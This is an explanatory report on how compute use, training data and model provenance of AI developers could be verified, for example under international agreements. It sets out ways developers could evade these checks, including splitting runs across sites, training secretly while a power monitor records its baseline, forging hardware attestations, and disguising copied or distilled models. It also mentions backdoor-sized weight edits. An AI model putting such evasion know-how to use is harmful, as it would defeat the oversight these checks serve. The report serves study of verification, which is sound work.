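The run needs H ÷ a, or about 1.16 million chip-days. Spread over a year, that takes 3,171 chips at full speed, which is 0.32 per cent of the developer's stock. A chip that takes a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95 per cent chance of taking at least one in a month. One random inspection therefore has about a 0.30 per cent chance of finding evidence. The chance of finding nothing falls to 10 per cent after 763 inspections, or about 63 a month for a year.

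Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so a single person could do this job. The workload depends mainly on how large the run is compared with the whole stock of chips. With the other values unchanged, the formula gives these numbers of inspections per year:

| Size of run | 1 million chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 7,600 | 76,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 760 | 7,600 |
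| 10^27 FLOP | 75 | 760 |

Faster chips increase the number of inspections and inspectors needed, because a developer can do the same training run with fewer chips. Shavit calculated that detecting a training run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, among ten million chips three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year and 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

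The 90 per cent chance of detection applies only to runs that reach at least twice the limit of 10^26 operations. Snapshots from the first 10^26 can't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. To catch a run that only just reaches 10^26, the auditor has to halve H, which doubles the work to about 1,530 inspections a year. Raising the chance of detection to 99 per cent also doubles the work. However, Shavit assumes that the developer's chips run at full speed, which real chips don't do. At 40 per cent utilisation, the hidden run would occupy about 7,900 chips, and 300 inspections would be enough.

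A developer might try to hide a training run by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit calculates that this raises its chance of escaping detection by less than 5 per cent, because inspectors get more opportunities to find each chip. Several developers could also each contribute a few chips to a shared run. The auditor would then have to treat all their chips as one stock, which moves the calculation towards the right-hand column of the table.

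The larger assumptions concern the hardware. The auditor has to know about every chip and be able to choose freely among them. The firmware has to take the snapshots faithfully and find the weights in the chip's memory, where different programs put them in different places. Physical tampering has to leave marks an inspector can see. Shavit thinks a well-resourced government with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's security, but would find the damage very hard to hide. Until chips can reliably detect AI training, some chips would need exemptions for other scientific work, and the guarantee would not cover them.

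With these settings, the scheme catches a run within a month of its end. An auditor could catch it earlier by setting H to a fraction of the limit and inspecting chips continuously, but this would require more inspections.

### Making the hours add up

Compute accounting looks for chip time that the developer has not explained, while Shavit's inspectors look for a single chip used in a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) splits the verification of declared work into confirming that models and their outputs came from the computations the developer described, and confirming that those models, data and code have the required properties. To check for undeclared work, the auditor has to account for all the activity in known data centres, which is the role of compute accounting, and also make sure that no hidden data centres exist.

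In one version, computers that both sides trust re-run samples of the declared jobs to check that the developer described them correctly. Sensors in the data centre, such as power meters, provide an estimate of the total computing done, which the auditor compares with the sum of the declared jobs.

The comparison again depends on utilisation. Suppose a developer declares a job that used its chips at 30 per cent of peak speed, when good engineers could have reached 40 per cent. The same job could have been done in three quarters of the time, and the auditor can't tell whether the remaining quarter went on inefficiency or on something else. Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem how to estimate the best achievable utilisation, and the expected power use, from a job and a description of the cluster. Some programs also repeat operations on purpose, for instance to save memory,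 so the auditor has to decide how much repetition is reasonable.

The auditor should also assume that any unexplained hours were used efficiently. A 10^26 run would take about 85 million H100-hours at DeepSeek's efficiency, but only 50 million at Grok 4's estimated efficiency. If an audit leaves 70 million hours unexplained, it rules out the run only for a developer as inefficient as DeepSeek was in 2024.

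Network traffic is another kind of evidence. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes devices that copy the data passing through a cable, or record fingerprints of it. Auditors could fit them to existing data centres, on the links to the outside world or between machines inside. They could then compare the copies or fingerprints with the log, as in the scheme from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*.

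A developer can also split a large job into pieces that each fall below a reporting limit, or disguise it as something else. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, and derive a method cloud providers might use to detect it. They are fairly optimistic about detection, but it depends on somebody seeing all the pieces, so a limit on each job is easier to evade than an account of everything a developer's chips did.

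### Reporting a whole company's computing

A limit on training runs doesn't cover the experiments that use most of a developer's research computing. In November 2026, Lifland proposed, for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, verified disclosures of how developers allocate their computing power, which would cover those experiments too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) works out a method for this.

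The company would first log every job. A research job's entry would include its owner, the type of chip, the hours, the code and the datasets. It would also identify any AI agent that started the job and any jobs or agents that the job itself started, so an auditor could follow a chain of automated experiments. An entry for a job that answers a customer would include the customer's account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the answers were later used in training. It would also include the conversation, unless the customer's contract forbade the company to keep it.

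Next, the company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs into categories with help from AI and human reviewers. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with made-up figures for one company that is slowing down and one that isn't.

| Use of computing | No slowdown | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer answers that feed into training | 2% | 1% |
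| Other answers to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities research covers any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes experiments on algorithms, producing and filtering data, training, and the inference that supports these. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't make large capability gains with computing that falls outside the definition.

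The company would publish its figures about every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. A report could therefore appear partway through a three-week training run.

Lifland says the auditor has to verify both that the computing it can see is allocated as the company claims and that the company isn't using other computing out of the auditor's sight. Misclassified research would defeat the first check, and borrowed or rented chips could defeat the second.

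Readers outside the company could help with the first part. Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as harmless. The company would pick them at random, giving each project a chance of selection proportional to the computing it used. If a tenth of the computing classed as harmless had gone to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one wrongly classed project. If the share was a fiftieth, the chance would be only 45 per cent. Readers would also have to recognise the project as capabilities research from a short description written by the company.

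Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure to slow down would have strong reasons to exploit its gaps. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent even then, but nobody has yet run such a system. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published the proposal quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

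Even with an error of 6 percentage points, an auditor could confirm that a company had cut capabilities research from 66 per cent of its computing to 20 per cent. But if the error is a share of all the company's computing, it could hide a large training run. For the company with 100,000 H100s, it comes to about 53 million chip-hours, slightly more than a 10^26 run needs. For a company with a million H100s, it would be enough for ten such runs. The idle share could also hide a run, since 7 per cent of the smaller company's 876 million chip-hours is 61 million. These disclosures could therefore support a cap on research computing, but a ban on single large runs would also need something like Shavit's inspections.

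Dean and Larsen also worry that executives might lie, or that staff might hide work from them. They want companies to publish the reports where false statements are punished, first in the safety frameworks required by California's SB 53 and later in financial disclosures. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures before anyone else does.

### From designs to working monitors

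Most of this technology doesn't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the great majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research and development. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified, but warned that many of the technologies hadn't been built or hadn't faced serious attempts to defeat them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for a complete system, asks readers to look for flaws in the design before anyone tries to break the system in a laboratory.

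The checks that need no new technology could start sooner. Inspectors can count chips, and companies can keep logs. Baker and colleagues also list whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. Both have precedents in other fields, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors can do without some of the technology if a developer lets them walk around its data centres.

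Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written after the open letter of July 2026, describes two projects to build systems that check how AI chips are used. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with network taps to record the traffic and a way to recompute the declared work. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the monitors and publishes the results, including the failures. A rack is much smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips, but it is enough to show whether the components work together.

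The most detailed test results so far come from a simpler device. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, while it was idle, training or running inference. The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and measures the current without touching the wire. An operator can alter the power readings that a chip's own software reports, but an external sensor doesn't rely on them.

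Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, idling and inference, and used it to flag anything that looked different, so the method needed no examples of forbidden training. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of training, even when Kimpson disguised them in five ways. In one set of tests, where the chip alternated between hidden training and declared inference, the model detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

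Scher and Thiergart expected that work would be hard to classify by power use if a government was trying to cheat, but thought it might be feasible with correctly labelled examples. Kimpson's monitor also depends on such examples. If the recording of permitted work leaves something out, the failure is obvious, as when a monitor trained without examples of idling sounded the alarm during 99.97 per cent of idle time. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal. It can then miss hidden training without raising any alarms during permitted work. An inspector would have to supervise the recording or make it on a machine that both sides trust.

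False alarms could be a problem at scale. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, which is too little data to estimate the rate well. If every chip in a data centre of 100,000 behaved the same way, an auditor would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run would set off thousands of monitors together, so the auditor could investigate only when many went off at once. This kind of monitor also can't measure the size of a run or identify the model. It could help enforce a complete halt to training, but under an agreement that allowed runs up to 10^26 FLOP, the auditor would still have to add up the hours.

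## Proving how a model was trained and what it came from

An auditor who has accounted for every chip-hour still doesn't know what the chips did. A developer might say it trained a model from scratch on licensed text, when it started from another company's model or added a large collection of hacking tutorials. If the developer cooperates, an auditor can check the training records. If it doesn't, the auditor can still examine the finished model for signs of where it came from.

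### The training transcript

Under Shavit's 2023 design, developers would keep a training transcript containing everything needed to repeat a run, including the training data in the order it was used, the settings, and the checkpoints saved along the way. The settings include the random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random-number generator. The data and settings almost entirely determine the final weights, so an auditor could in principle repeat the run and check whether it produces the same model.

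A government that routinely repeated whole training runs would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined, according to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023). An auditor can instead re-run a few segments. It loads one checkpoint, trains the model on the next data listed in the developer's transcript, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. The developer has to hand over the transcript before learning which segments the auditor will choose.

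Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and 5 per cent of them are false. If the auditor re-runs 59 at random, it has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^59) of picking at least one false segment. This costs about 6 per cent as much as the original run, or $29 million for a run like Grok 4. If only one segment is false, the auditor has a 6 per cent chance of finding it with the same 59 re-runs.

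### From proving ownership to proving what data went in

Jia and colleagues introduced this kind of checking in 2021 as "proof-of-learning", to settle disputes over who owned a model. The company that trained the model has the transcript, which a thief who copied the weights would lack. The scheme only had to stop forgeries that took less computing than the original training run. Later researchers showed that proofs in some early schemes could be forged.

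A regulator needs a stronger guarantee, because a developer that wants to hide its training data may be willing to spend a lot on a false transcript. Choi and colleagues call this guarantee "proof-of-training-data". It has to convince an auditor that the declared data, and no other dataset, produced the weights.

One safeguard is to make the data determine the random seed. The developer computes a hash of the whole dataset and combines it with a small random number to get the seed, which fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of the dataset would change the entire order. Because the developer learns the seed only after fixing the data, it can't choose a convenient starting point or design examples that push the weights in a particular direction.

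Choi and colleagues also found that language models are temporarily better at predicting text they have just trained on. The auditor subtracts the model's error on a training example from its average error on text the developer kept out of training. This score jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the example, and then fades. If a developer invented a checkpoint or skipped some of the declared data, the jump is missing. With a sample of 1 per cent of the data, these tests use about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original run, and they can cover every segment.

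The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. They then tried to pass off false transcripts, and the tests exposed those that joined two separate runs and those with made-up checkpoints. The jump in the score also appeared in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers had published the exact data order. It was clearer in the version with a billion parameters than in the one with 70 million.

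Undeclared data was harder to catch. When the researchers added 5 per cent extra data from computer code to one segment, the memorisation test did not detect it, since an auditor can test only the examples it knows about. However, the weights had moved unusually far during that segment, and re-running it produced a clear mismatch. Choi and colleagues admit that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection.

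The seed method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data and nobody can fix that data in advance. This is a larger gap now than in 2023, because developers do more reinforcement learning. Scale is another concern, since a run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 15 million times larger than the GPT-2 run, which took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb.

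### Why a re-run doesn't match exactly

Re-running a segment usually gives slightly different weights, even if the developer was honest, because computers round numbers and the rounded result can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

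Real chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers at a time and split the work among many small processors. The order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software and sometimes which processor finishes first. Each weight update builds on the last, so small differences can grow.

The auditor therefore has to accept an approximate match. Choi and colleagues use this measure:

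error = distance between the re-run and reported checkpoints ÷ average distance the two moved from the starting checkpoint

If both moved 10 units and ended up 0.3 units apart, the error is 3 per cent. An auditor can repeat honest segments several times to see how much error to expect. If it sets the tolerance too low, it will accuse honest developers, and if it sets it too high, it will miss small changes to the weights that could be enough to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

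*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava et al., 2024) describes a way for an auditor to re-run training and get exactly the same weights as the developer. The developer trains at higher numerical precision than it needs, rounds the intermediate results, and records which way it rounded whenever a number was close to a rounding boundary. The auditor then makes the same rounding decisions. This gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, for GPT-2 and for a small image model. The auditor still needs suitable chips and access to the developer's secrets to re-run the training.

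### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The developer would publish commitments to its training data and final weights. Like a hash, a commitment fixes the data it is made from without disclosing it. The developer would then prove that the declared training method had produced those weights from that data. The auditor could check the proof without re-running any of the training or trusting the developer's computers.

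Such proofs are extremely slow to produce because they have to cover every update to the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs about 15 minutes per update for VGG-11, a small image classifier. Even at that speed, proving the 18,000 updates in the GPT-2 run would take more than six months, and each of those updates involved far more arithmetic than one for VGG-11. Another system can take around 100 hours to prove that a developer trained with a particular privacy method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

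Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by proving only a measurement of the trained model. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the model's error on a set of texts, and the developer commits to the model's weights. The auditor reveals the texts only after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the model and proves that the committed weights produced the reported score. The computation needed doesn't depend on the length of the original training run.

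Generating the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second for a text of 512 tokens. These times cover only the main operations in the model, not a complete proof.

A regulator could use this method to check whether a model exceeds a capability threshold, since the regulator could learn the model's test score without seeing its weights. But a developer could also produce a valid proof for a model trained on forbidden data or with more FLOP than the limit allowed. The developer could also commit to a weaker model than the one it sells, so the auditor would need separate evidence that customers' answers came from the committed weights.

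### Chips that sign what they ran

With secure hardware, the auditor relies on a chip's record of what it ran. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. When a job starts, the secure system hashes the code and signs the hash, and the auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. If the code also records hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces, the signed record links that data to those weights.

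Nvidia's H100 already has a mode that supports this kind of signed report and encrypts data passing in and out of the chip. Phala Network, a company that sells such secure computing, reported in 2024 that the mode slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7 per cent on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Those measurements were for inference. A large training run also moves a great deal of data between chips, and encrypting that traffic slows the run further.

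The larger problem is that the developer usually owns the building where the chips are. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment costing under $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the signing keys of Intel and AMD processors. They could then forge reports that unprotected work had run on secure Nvidia hardware. A signature from a developer's own data centre is therefore better evidence if inspectors can also check the servers for tampering.

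The methods ask the parties to trust different things:

| Method | What a valid result shows | What the parties must trust | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running segments | The declared data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next | The auditor, with the developer's data and weights | 124 million parameters (GPT-2) |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The declared method turned the committed data into the committed weights | The cryptography | A small image classifier (VGG-11) |
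| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | The committed weights achieve the score | The cryptography | 13 billion parameters, main operations only |
| Secure hardware | A genuine chip ran particular code | The chip makers, and the absence of tampering | 70 billion parameters, inference only |

### Comparing two models' weights

An auditor with a model's weights but no transcript can still find out whether the developer built the model from an earlier one. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a model's internal units are in an arbitrary order. A developer could swap the third and seventh units in a layer, along with their connections, and the model would give the same answers. Training starts from random weights, so there is no particular reason for the third unit of one company's model to resemble the third unit of another's. But if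 a developer continues to train an existing model, the units normally stay where they were.

The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matches are in the same order. With only ten units, two independent models would match in perfect order about once in 3.6 million tries, and real models have thousands of units in each layer. The ordering gives an exact p-value, which is the probability that independent models would match at least this well. This p-value is valid whatever data the models were trained on.

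Zhu and colleagues tried the method on 21 public models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, including one in which the later model had trained on another 750 billion tokens. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the test correctly found no evidence that one came from the other.

A developer could defeat the simple version by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test using two sets of weights that a developer would have to shuffle in the same way to keep the model working. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but it separated the same related and unrelated pairs, and it still worked after the researchers replaced a layer and retrained that layer from scratch. It also identified which layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

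This test would help enforce a rule that counts all the FLOP behind a model. A developer might present a model as the product of a small new run when it was made by further training a model from the year before, which had used far more compute. The test could reveal that the two models are related, though the auditor would need release dates or records to establish which came first.

### Testing a model from its answers

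Many companies let outsiders use a model but not download its weights. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, showed that the order of the training data can help identify where such a model came from. Language models tend to memorise text from late in training better than text from early on. Suppose Alice trained a model on randomly shuffled data and suspects that Bob's model is derived from it. An unrelated model should, on average, predict her later examples no better than her earlier ones. If Bob's model predicts the later ones better, it probably came from hers.

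The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over enough text. The researchers tested more than 40 public models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, that other developers had made by further training Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. The three models with the weakest evidence had also lost some quality, as they had become much worse at predicting the original training text.

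The same method exposed a mistake in a published record. According to its documentation, Pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a dataset with duplicates removed. But its responses matched the order of the data in the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10^−60. Researchers had been using the model to study how training works, apparently without noticing the mistake.

This test requires knowing the order in which the original developer trained on its data, which most companies keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a company could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as its Wikipedia articles.

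In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) use multiple-choice questions instead. For each original model, they choose 40 questions that it consistently gets wrong in an unusual way, then check whether a suspect model chooses the same wrong answers. In one example, a model that Alibaba had made by further training the original gave the same answer on 39 of the 40 questions. An unrelated model matched on 10, the number expected from random guessing among four options.

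Their main experiment covered 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, and 98 of the pairs were related. Stemma detected 87.8 per cent of the related pairs, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Its detection rate was 93.5 per cent in a separate experiment where the researchers changed the instructions and settings under which the suspect models ran. But they didn't test it against developers trying to avoid detection, and they warn that a developer who knew where the questions came from could alter a model's answers to them.

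Even a false-positive rate of 1 per cent can be a problem if an auditor screens many models. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models come from a protected original. On average, the test would flag about nine of those and about ten of the others. The auditor would have good reason to ask for a transcript, but not enough evidence to punish anyone. Zhang and colleagues also say that nobody should use a Stemma score as the only basis for enforcement.

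Error rates depend heavily on how researchers set up the comparison. A 2025 test by Nikolic and colleagues compares the next words that two models produce. In *Witness Overlap* (2026), the test identified 146 of 160 related pairs among 176 models, with one false positive in 2,400 unrelated pairs. In the Stemma experiment, it detected 19 per cent of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Much of the difference seems to come from prompting, since Zhang and colleagues queried some models as chatbots and others with plain text. When they used plain text throughout, Nikolic's test was slightly better than Stemma at ranking the pairs overall, but Stemma still detected more related pairs at the 1 per cent false-positive rate.

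### Distillation is harder to detect

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer can start the student from random weights, which leaves no copied units for the weight tests to detect. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher. The auditor has to look for similarities in behaviour instead, but these can have other causes, such as two developers training on the same public data or distilling the same third model.

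Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that looking at the student alone often gave the wrong teacher. Some text is simply easy for any model to predict. They therefore compare the student with an earlier version of itself, and calculate how much better the later version predicts each possible teacher's outputs:

score = earlier version's error − later version's error

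If the error on one candidate teacher's text falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and the error on every other candidate's text falls by only 0.1, the first candidate is probably the teacher.

The researchers distilled 24 students from three teachers and kept the 19 that had improved on their original models. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. It also picked correctly from ten candidates for seven models that other developers had distilled from DeepSeek's R1. In one experiment, the method could identify the teacher after the student had trained on only 32 of the teacher's answers.

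These results assume that the true teacher is among the candidates. In a real investigation, the auditor may have to decide whether the developer distilled any of them. Rawat and colleagues do this by requiring the leading candidate to beat the next one by a set margin. With the margin that worked best for their own students, the test was right in 86 per cent of cases for those students but only 54 per cent for the seven outside models. Recalibrating the margin on other students of R1 raised the figure for the outside models to 93 per cent. The method was much less reliable with a teacher not used in the calibration. When the researchers then removed the true teacher from the list, the test wrongly identified another candidate as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

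The method depends heavily on the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes out before its answer. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, they didn't identify it as the teacher of any of the seven models. Companies that hide their models' reasoning, or show only a summary, therefore make it harder for outsiders to tell who has distilled those models.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, test for distillation more directly. They train some models on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then check which group the suspect model resembles. The test identified every distilled suspect at a 2 per cent significance level, but they tried only one teacher and one type of small student model.

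The teacher's owner can make detection easier by marking the model's output in advance. A watermark slightly changes which words a model chooses, and a student trained on enough of its output picks up the pattern. *Watermark Basins* (2026) distilled 1,200 students from a watermarked teacher for each watermark setting, using 24 student architectures. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent in one of the harder settings, its detector caught 45 per cent of the students, while an earlier method caught 1.3 per cent. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) uses a stand-in for the unknown student to choose the words that will leave the most detectable traces. Such marks can't help with outputs that a company has already sold without them, and Rawat and colleagues note that further training can often weaken or remove a watermark.

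### The distillation dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object that the companies broke the American firms' terms of use and got around regional restrictions, partly through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They also say the Chinese government probably knew about this.

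The advisory makes specific claims about what the companies took. For example, it says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. But for DeepSeek and Moonshot, the two companies it covers in most detail, it lists models and skills without the account logs or statistical tests readers would need to check the claims.

Some of the dates are also puzzling. The agencies list models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, and they say that R1 came out in early 2025. The list includes Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 after their first release, which may explain some of the later models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the stated period. This discrepancy doesn't show that the accusation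 is false, but an auditor would want the agencies to explain it.

The NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The figure matches the 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3, priced at $2 an hour. If the agencies are right, an audit of the chip-hours could confirm the reported computing and still miss much of what went into the model.

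China rejected the accusations the next day. The commerce ministry called them groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The foreign ministry called them unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

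The two governments also disagree about how much distillation matters. The advisory calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven China-based labs, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. A count of the tokens a company extracted wouldn't show how much those tokens improved its models.

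Outside researchers have found only tentative evidence of which models learned from which. Rawat and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and found that OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of its possible teachers. For Alibaba's later QwQ-32B, the leading candidate was R1, another Chinese model. They call these results preliminary because real models may have several teachers and the candidates may have learned from one another.

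Even a better test of the models' behaviour couldn't show whether a company had permission to use the data or had gone through a transfer station. To establish that, an independent auditor would need the American companies' account logs. The auditor would also need the Chinese companies' training records to check whether data from those accounts went into the models.

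## Undeclared training and the limits of looking back

A developer could describe ten training runs accurately and leave out an eleventh. All ten would pass when an auditor re-ran segments or compared weights, but the claim "we trained nothing above 10^26 FLOP last year" could still be false. Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out.

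An auditor can test whether declarations of past training are correct by examining the declared runs. Whether they are complete also depends on chips the auditor may not know about, so in that respect past training isn't always easier to check than future training.

Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheater will choose whichever violation the auditor is least likely to detect. Suppose an auditor would catch 95 per cent of false declarations and 90 per cent of secret runs in known data centres, but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres. The auditor's chance of catching a careful cheater is then about 30 per cent, and better methods for re-running declared work won't raise it. A search for hidden data centres is unnecessary if a company only wants to prove that it trained a particular model on licensed text, because that claim doesn't require a complete record of the company's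 training.

### What an auditor could miss

A register that tracks new chips from the factory would miss the millions already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

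An auditor can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house only about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, though it was looking just for large sites.

A hidden run can also be split across many sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a run that needs 100,000 H100s, divided among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. They think a government set on breaking an agreement could easily afford this even if it cost 30 per cent more than using a single site. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. This is one reason they would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Another is that few factories make the chips, while more than 80 per cent of data centre power is used for things other than AI.

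Old training runs are harder to check than recent ones because the developer may have deleted the logs and replaced the chips, and the engineers may have left. An audit of last year's training can therefore be much stronger than an audit of training from five years ago.

Copied weights raise a different problem, because adding up chip-hours can't reveal an extra copy. Scher and Thiergart think the best hope is to keep weights inside a few secure sites, and they warn that security good enough to stop the most capable governments could take many years to build.

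Someone who already has a capable model may also need much less computing to make it dangerous. One of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. At Grok 4's estimated efficiency, 100 H100s could perform that much computation in three weeks.

### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten define the enforcement breaking point as the FLOP threshold, or an equivalent measure, at which violations become too small for a policy to remain effective. They divide enforcement into preventing violations on monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls, because the other two tasks involve chips that are already known.

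Outsiders can probably find most sites that nobody is trying to hide, down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. If the owner is hiding a site, one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected, although a site at the top of that range would probably be difficult to conceal.

Cooling equipment explains much of the change. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container.

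The last two columns of this table show how long each site would need for a training run at Grok 4's estimated efficiency. The proposals that cap the size of a run outright set the cap between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

| H100s at the site | How visible it is | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 3 weeks | 5 hours |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable unless concealed | 7 months | 2 days |
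| 1,000 | Resembles an ordinary commercial building | 5.7 years | 3 weeks |
| 100 | No distinctive outside features | 57 years | 7 months |

At a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the smallest sites hardly matter on their own. But about 5,700 H100s could finish a training run of that size in a year, and a site with that many chips is too small for satellites to detect reliably. At a limit of 10^24 FLOP, even a container of chips could exceed the limit within a year.

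The figure of 10,000 is based on a single public analysis that used a computer program to classify satellite images of data centres. The program recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four sites is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

A limit meant to prevent a particular capability will also have to fall over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years, close to the breaking point. The claim "nobody has a model this capable" therefore gets harder to satisfy, unlike the claim "nobody trained a model above 10^26 FLOP in 2026".

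### Evidence from outside

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of evidence a government could collect without the other side's permission. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment and detect heat. Customs records can show that a country has imported far more chips than its declared data centres need, and banks can report unusual payments to chip makers. Electricity data can reveal a large unexplained load, though Wasil and colleagues warn that rough measurements may catch only large violations.

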